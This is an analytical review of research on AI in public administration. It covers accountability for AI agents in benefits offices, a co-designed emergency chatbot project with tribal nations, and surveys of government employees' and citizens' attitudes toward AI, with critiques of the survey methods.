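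AI agents fit poorly into the four-stage framework, in which government uses an AI system in its decisions and a caseworker can accept or reject the result. An agent in the benefits office might request bank records, write to the claimant, wait ten days and close the file when no reply comes. Each step is minor, but together they determine the outcome without a caseworker clearly making a decision at any point. The office would have to choose in advance which steps need a person's approval and keep a record of the rest. It would also have to assess impact continuously, since a change in the agent's instructions could alter thousands of cases overnight.

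Bullock and Chen's editorial is a research agenda and leaves the question of accountability open. Chen's older principle, that final responsibility stays with government, is a partial answer. An agent can't lose its job or face questions from a legislature, so a named official has to answer for its role and permissions. But if that official has stopped checking the agent's work, as Bullock and Chen fear, the responsibility is only nominal.

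### The tribal emergency project

Chen has tried out his ideas about participation most fully in a project with Native American tribes on chatbots for emergency management. According to Penn State's *DASS*, the US National Science Foundation funded it with $749,232 for the three years to September 2026, with Chen as principal investigator and Tsai and Zendejas as co-investigators. They set out to build a working chatbot with two Midwestern tribal nations, and to develop and validate a framework for keeping such software accountable to more than one government.

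Tribes are sovereign, so the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can't treat them as subordinates. Since 2013 a tribe has been able to ask the president for a disaster declaration directly, without going through a state. The tribe has to document the damage and complete the process within 30 days, and the damage should come to at least $250,000. This is a lot of work for a small emergency office. Many tribes rely on a state's declaration instead, which limits their sovereignty and may affect the funds they receive.

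The team had begun this work before the grant. *Co-Design Smart Disaster Management Systems with Indigenous Communities* describes how Tsai, Huang and colleagues interviewed four emergency managers, then built Emergency Reporter, a chatbot through which residents could report flood damage. It stored the reports in a database that managers could view as a table. Twenty-eight people tried it at a workshop in Omaha in November 2022. The managers liked the prospect of fewer phone calls, and one participant suggested that the chatbot also ask how the neighbours were doing. Before a second workshop, on drones, the researchers obtained formal resolutions of support from both the Omaha Tribe and the Sac and Fox Nation.

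The enthusiasm is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the designers were presenting their own product and the audience included university staff and students as well as tribal leaders.

In October 2023, Gupta, Chen and Tsai asked 18 people on the Omaha reservation to try the free version of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot then based on GPT-3.5, and to say what they were thinking as they used it (*Utilizing Large Language Models in Tribal Emergency Management*, 2024). The participants found it easy to use, but found its answers too generic and too long for an emergency. When they asked about the tribe, it left out treaties and land history, and one participant noticed that it described FEMA's relations with tribes without the controversies. Others asked how people in remote areas would use a chatbot if they had no internet connection.

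In a test of an emergency chatbot, one participant typed that her husband was having a heart attack and asked for help. Her message revealed a danger in the design, because frightened people may treat the chatbot as a way to call an ambulance. She suggested that the chatbot be able to alert a real person when someone can't speak on the phone.

Newer models have made some of these complaints out of date, such as the lack of information after September 2021. But better models don't provide internet access or settle who controls a tribe's cultural data. Gupta and colleagues think the tribe should control it. The study covered one tribe, and many participants were officials, including a judge, a council member and two public safety directors. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge a power imbalance between researchers and participants.

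Chen believes designing the system jointly changed the relationship with tribal nations. In the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Elevating Indigenous Voices in AI* (2024), he said they became more invested once they saw their input was critical to the project's success.

The 2025 framework draws on this experience and has three levels. The laws and policies between the governments form the base and are the hardest to change. The next level is the rules for governing the software, and the top level is the technical design, which is the easiest to change. Results from the design should lead to changes in the rules, and eventually in the relations between governments. For the middle level, Chen, Tsai and Zendejas borrow five types of rule from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. These rules set who may take part, what positions they hold, what each position may decide, what information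 it gets, and how costs and benefits are shared. For example, a tribal emergency manager could hold the position of co-designer, with authority to choose features.

They wrote these rules for people and organisations, but the rules would also suit an AI agent. An agency could use them to specify the agent's role, the actions it may take and the records it may see. Doing so would answer several of the questions in the 2024 editorial.

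Chen, Tsai and Zendejas equate accountability with achieving policy objectives, which comes close to redefining it as effectiveness. This is a weakness in their framework, because an agency can meet its targets without answering to anyone. They let each party make its own assessment, so FEMA may judge the chatbot by whether it follows federal rules, and a tribe may judge it by whether it meets local needs. But they don't say whose assessment should prevail, so the problem of unranked values recurs between governments. Sovereignty partly solves this because collaboration requires mutual consent, so a tribe can refuse to take part, though benefit claimants cannot.

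The 2025 paper is conceptual and identifies empirical testing as the next step. The earlier studies record what people thought of a prototype and of ChatGPT, but they don't measure whether a chatbot helped a tribe document more damage, meet the 30-day limit or obtain more aid.

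## What do government employees and citizens think of AI in government?

Chen wants officials and citizens to help shape government AI, so his approach depends partly on what they think of it. In his surveys, most American government employees expect AI to make agencies more efficient but are more divided about accountability, transparency and their own discretion. Citizens think less of a government when they learn that its software is biased or that the officials using it can't see how it works.

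### Why some employees support AI

Ahn and Chen (2022), in *Digital transformation toward AI-augmented public administration*, surveyed US government employees to find out what makes them willing to support AI at work. Support depended on whether employees thought AI would make their work more efficient and effective. It also depended on their long-term expectations about whether AI would assist workers or compete with them, whether it would benefit or harm humanity, and whether it could eventually make moral judgements. Employees' attitudes to an AI tool at work therefore seem to depend partly on their views of AI in general, which an agency can do little to change.

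Many of the employees had already used some form of AI at work, and they were much more supportive of it than those who hadn't. Ahn and Chen conclude that agencies should train their staff in AI to improve both their understanding and their opinion of it.

This advice assumes that familiarity leads to support. A survey taken once can't show that, because it measures both at the same time. Using AI may lead people to support it, but people who already support it may also be the first to try it. A person's job and workplace may also explain both. For example, a data analyst in a well-funded agency may have good AI tools and good reasons to like them, while a prison officer may have neither.

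In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 690 US local officials and found that those who had used ride-sharing apps before the pandemic were more supportive of self-driving vehicles. Riding with a human driver teaches a passenger very little about self-driving cars, so a general liking for new technology is a more likely explanation than anything learned from the rides. It could also account for some of the support that Ahn and Chen found among people who had used AI.

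Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. Three-quarters of those who used AI were optimistic about it in their field, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't. The researchers acknowledge that the optimism may have come before the use. 11 per cent of respondents had tried AI at work and stopped, so experience doesn't always make people keen.

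An agency could test the advice by training half its offices this year, chosen at random, and the other half next year. It would have to think about what counts as success, because training that shows caseworkers how often a model makes mistakes might lower their support for it but make them better at using it.

Willingness to use AI may not predict use. Lin (2026), in *Three Cheers for AI?*, tested a standard theory of technology adoption on Taiwanese civil servants. In this theory, people who expect a tool to be useful and easy to use are more likely to intend to use it, and people who intend to use it are more likely to do so. Lin found the reverse at both steps. Civil servants with a stronger intention to use generative AI, for example, reported using it less. A problem with the questions could explain this strange result, although the pattern persisted when Lin tried other statistical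 models. In 12 follow-up interviews, civil servants described using AI occasionally, when it suited a task, and having to weigh drawbacks such as the need to check its facts. Lin concludes that a stated intention mostly expresses general approval. Ahn and Chen's measure of willingness may also mostly reflect general approval.

### What employees expect AI to improve

For *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values*, Chen, Ahn and Wang surveyed 323 US government employees. They asked how much AI would improve four aspects of government:

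| Percentage expecting | No improvement | Modest | Substantial | Transformative | Substantial or transformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3 | 20 | 46 | 32 | 78 |
| Effectiveness | 4 | 31 | 48 | 18 | 65 |
| Decision making | 7 | 32 | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Accountability | 13 | 33 | 38 | 16 | 54 |

The scale had no option for "worse", so the 43 people who expected no improvement in accountability may include some who thought it would decline. The 24-point gap between efficiency and accountability is more informative than either figure alone because the same people rated both on the same scale.

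Answers to three other questions leaned the opposite way. Respondents rated negative statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. About 48 per cent agreed at least slightly that AI was likely to harm transparency, and 31 per cent disagreed. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AI would take away their discretion, and 32 per cent disagreed. Forty-seven per cent agreed that goal-setting for government AI couldn't fully consider social values beyond technical efficiency. Many agreed only slightly, and without them agreement falls to about 30 per cent on transparency and discretion.

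The wording probably raised these figures, since people tend to agree with statements in surveys. The statement on transparency also included a reason, "due to the technical nature of the algorithm", so someone who thinks the real obstacle is vendors' secrecy had no clear answer to give. A more neutral question would ask whether transparency would rise, fall or stay the same.

One set of questions offered only degrees of improvement and the other presented only harms, so the answers can't show whether these employees were hopeful or worried on balance. Many were probably both, since someone can expect AI to save time and also expect to lose discretion. The loss of discretion may even explain the time saved, if the agency lets software settle cases that officials used to think about.

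### Who should see the workings, and who should take part

Most respondents favoured openness, though more favoured it for managers than for the public. Three-quarters agreed that government managers should have information about how the algorithms were developed, and 64 per cent agreed that the public should. For information about the data, 80 per cent agreed for managers and 64 per cent for the public. "Information about the data" could just be a description of where the records came from, so these answers don't show that respondents wanted agencies to publish people's records. It was also easy to agree, because the questions didn't mention any loss of privacy or the money and staff time openness might require.

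Chen, Ahn and Wang then asked at which of the four stages of AI use officials and the public should take part. Thirty-six per cent wanted officials involved at every stage, but only 24 per cent wanted the same for the public. The table below adds these people to those who chose a single stage:

| Stage | Wanted officials involved (%) | Wanted the public involved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | 50 | 38 |
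| Developing the system | 63 | 45 |
| Using it in decisions | 51 | 50 |
| Assessing impact | 43 | 39 |

Employees were least likely to want the public involved in the two stages Chen stresses most, setting goals and assessing impact. An agency that follows his advice should therefore expect some resistance from its own staff, though his case for participation doesn't depend on its popularity with officials.

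The format of the question makes the resistance hard to measure. Each person could give only one answer, so someone who wanted the public to help with goals and impact, but not with development, had to pick one of the two or choose "all of the above". Respondents also could not answer "none".

### Who answered the surveys

If the 323 employees were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five points either way, and neither the 48 nor the 51 per cent would be clearly different from half. But the sample may not have been random. The article cites a 2017 paper by Stritch and colleagues on using Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in public administration research. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Chen, Ahn and Wang recruited people there. People who do paid tasks online are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the average official, and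 researchers may be unable to check that they work for the government.

Ahn and Chen also surveyed US government employees. If the two papers draw on the same respondents, their results should count as one piece of evidence.

Two surveys from early 2025 found different rates of AI use, perhaps because of how they chose their samples. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed 950 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 70 per cent had used generative AI at work. Gerald Young's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (2025) reported a survey of 2,000 state and local employees for the MissionSquare Research Institute. The institute weighted the answers to match the real workforce, and only 46 per cent used AI tools in their work.

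The samples don't explain the whole gap. The Prolific figure includes federal employees and people who had tried generative AI and given it up. Small changes in wording also matter. In Young's survey, 54 per cent said they didn't use AI tools, but only 39 per cent answered "never" when asked how often they "interact" with them. Still, Esnaashari and colleagues accept that people on Prolific may be more likely to use AI, and the same may be true of a sample from Mechanical Turk.

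### After generative AI reached the office

Chen's two papers came out in April 2022 and March 2023, so most of their respondents would have had little or no experience of ChatGPT at work. By January 2025, 17 per cent of the employees in Young's survey used AI every day. Half said it had improved the quality of their team's services, 46 per cent saw no effect and 4 per cent thought quality had fallen. Since so few chose "worse" when they could, the lack of that option in Chen's survey seems less serious, at least for effectiveness.

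The newer surveys, though, are mostly about different uses of AI. Young found that the most common uses were writing and processing documents. In every profession that Esnaashari and colleagues studied, generative AI was least common in work directly with the public. An official who likes how a chatbot drafts emails may feel differently about software that selects benefit claims for investigation.

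Of the employees in Young's survey who thought the question applied to them, 65 per cent said AI had made document processing more efficient, but only 47 per cent said it had made services fairer or less biased. Chen's respondents also expected AI to do more for efficiency than for accountability.

Employees were also less optimistic about AI that would be used to manage them. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values* was about AI in the work of government. In the experiment in *AI adoption in public administration*, public managers considered whether to introduce AI for internal management, and other staff considered whether they would accept it. Most were sceptical. The two findings are compatible, because employees can like AI as a tool and still not want it to manage them.

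Staff may not benefit from the time that AI saves. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 79 per cent of users said generative AI had made them more productive, and 29 per cent said it had increased what was expected of them.

The question about discretion is now the most dated. Chen, Ahn and Wang asked whether AI would take discretion away, as if agencies would impose it and officials would have no say. But in Young's survey, 56 per cent said their use of AI was a matter of their team's preference, and 34 per cent said their employer required it. Of the Americans Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 32 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI, less than half the share who had used generative AI. Officials can now choose to give up discretion by pasting a case into a chatbot and accepting its answer. The agency may not know, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

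Checks on AI-generated content seem weak. In Young's survey, 42 per cent of respondents said staff reviewed it always or most of the time, but 28 per cent said staff rarely or never did. Thirty per cent were very or extremely confident about making decisions based on AI output. The survey didn't distinguish between tasks where that confidence is reasonable and tasks where it is reckless.

These figures are a better argument for training than the one Ahn and Chen made. Only 38 per cent of Young's respondents had received training from their employer. (The report's summary gives 28 per cent, but its chart and main text both give 38.) More than half of Esnaashari and colleagues' respondents said there wasn't enough guidance. The British government had published a framework on generative AI for its own staff more than a year earlier, and 8 per cent of the UK respondents had heard of it. Staff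 who already use these tools need to know what data they may enter and which answers they must check, whether or not training makes them like AI more.

It would also address what worries them most. When Young's respondents picked their three main concerns, 45 per cent chose data privacy and security, 37 per cent chose reliability and 31 per cent chose job losses. Only 20 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI would replace their own job function. But both surveys are nearly two years old, and AI can now do much more of an office worker's job.

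### What citizens object to

Citizens rarely choose the software a government uses on them, so their willingness to adopt it matters less than how they judge the result. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, studied these judgments in an experiment with 1,460 American adults. Each read a short description of a government using software to support decisions in child welfare or criminal justice. Some descriptions, chosen at random, included a failure: the system was biased, the officials relying on it couldn't see how it reached its recommendations, or people lost contact with a human official. Participants then rated the government on measures such as trust and the quality of its services.

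The experiment randomly chose who read about a failure, so it can show cause and effect, which Ahn and Chen's survey can't. Reading about bias lowered people's ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, and reading about a lack of transparency lowered them by about a quarter. The larger drop would move someone with the median opinion to roughly the 37th percentile. The effects appeared in both policy areas, across political ideologies, and even among people the system wouldn't affect.

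That last result is encouraging for Chen's approach. If taxpayers object to unfair treatment of other people, people at public meetings are less likely to accept unfair treatment of a minority of claimants in exchange for efficiency. But disapproving in a questionnaire is easy, and nobody in the experiment had to choose between a fairer system and a cheaper one.

Schiff and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize fairness and transparency. They were less sure about human contact from the start. Many people value an official who can show empathy or bend a rule, and the researchers cite Indiana, where an automated welfare system that reduced contact with caseworkers contributed to a $437 million lawsuit. But people who have dealt with arbitrary or prejudiced officials may prefer software.

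Their transparency result is also relevant to the disclosure questions in Chen's survey. The officials in the experiment didn't understand the system, so citizens may have been reacting to officials' reliance on something they couldn't explain rather than to being uninformed themselves. Giving managers the details, as most of Chen's respondents wanted, might address some of that objection, but the experiment didn't test this.

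Chen has also co-written studies of citizens, including one from 2024 on how trust transfers to government AI systems and one from 2025 comparing how Eastern and Western users see AI explanations. In trust transfer, people who trust an institution extend that trust to something new it offers. *From institutional trust to AI adoption* applies the idea to public services in China, where people already routinely use online portals and apps to deal with the government. It also stresses that acceptance depends on the task and the stakes, so someone happy to let a chatbot answer questions about opening hours may not want it to assess their eligibility for a benefit.

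When people's trust in government extends to its software, it helps the government introduce bad systems as much as good ones. People who trust their government have less reason to ask how its software works, and they may not find out about a fault for years. Schiff and colleagues told their participants exactly what had gone wrong, whereas a real claimant may never learn that software flagged her.
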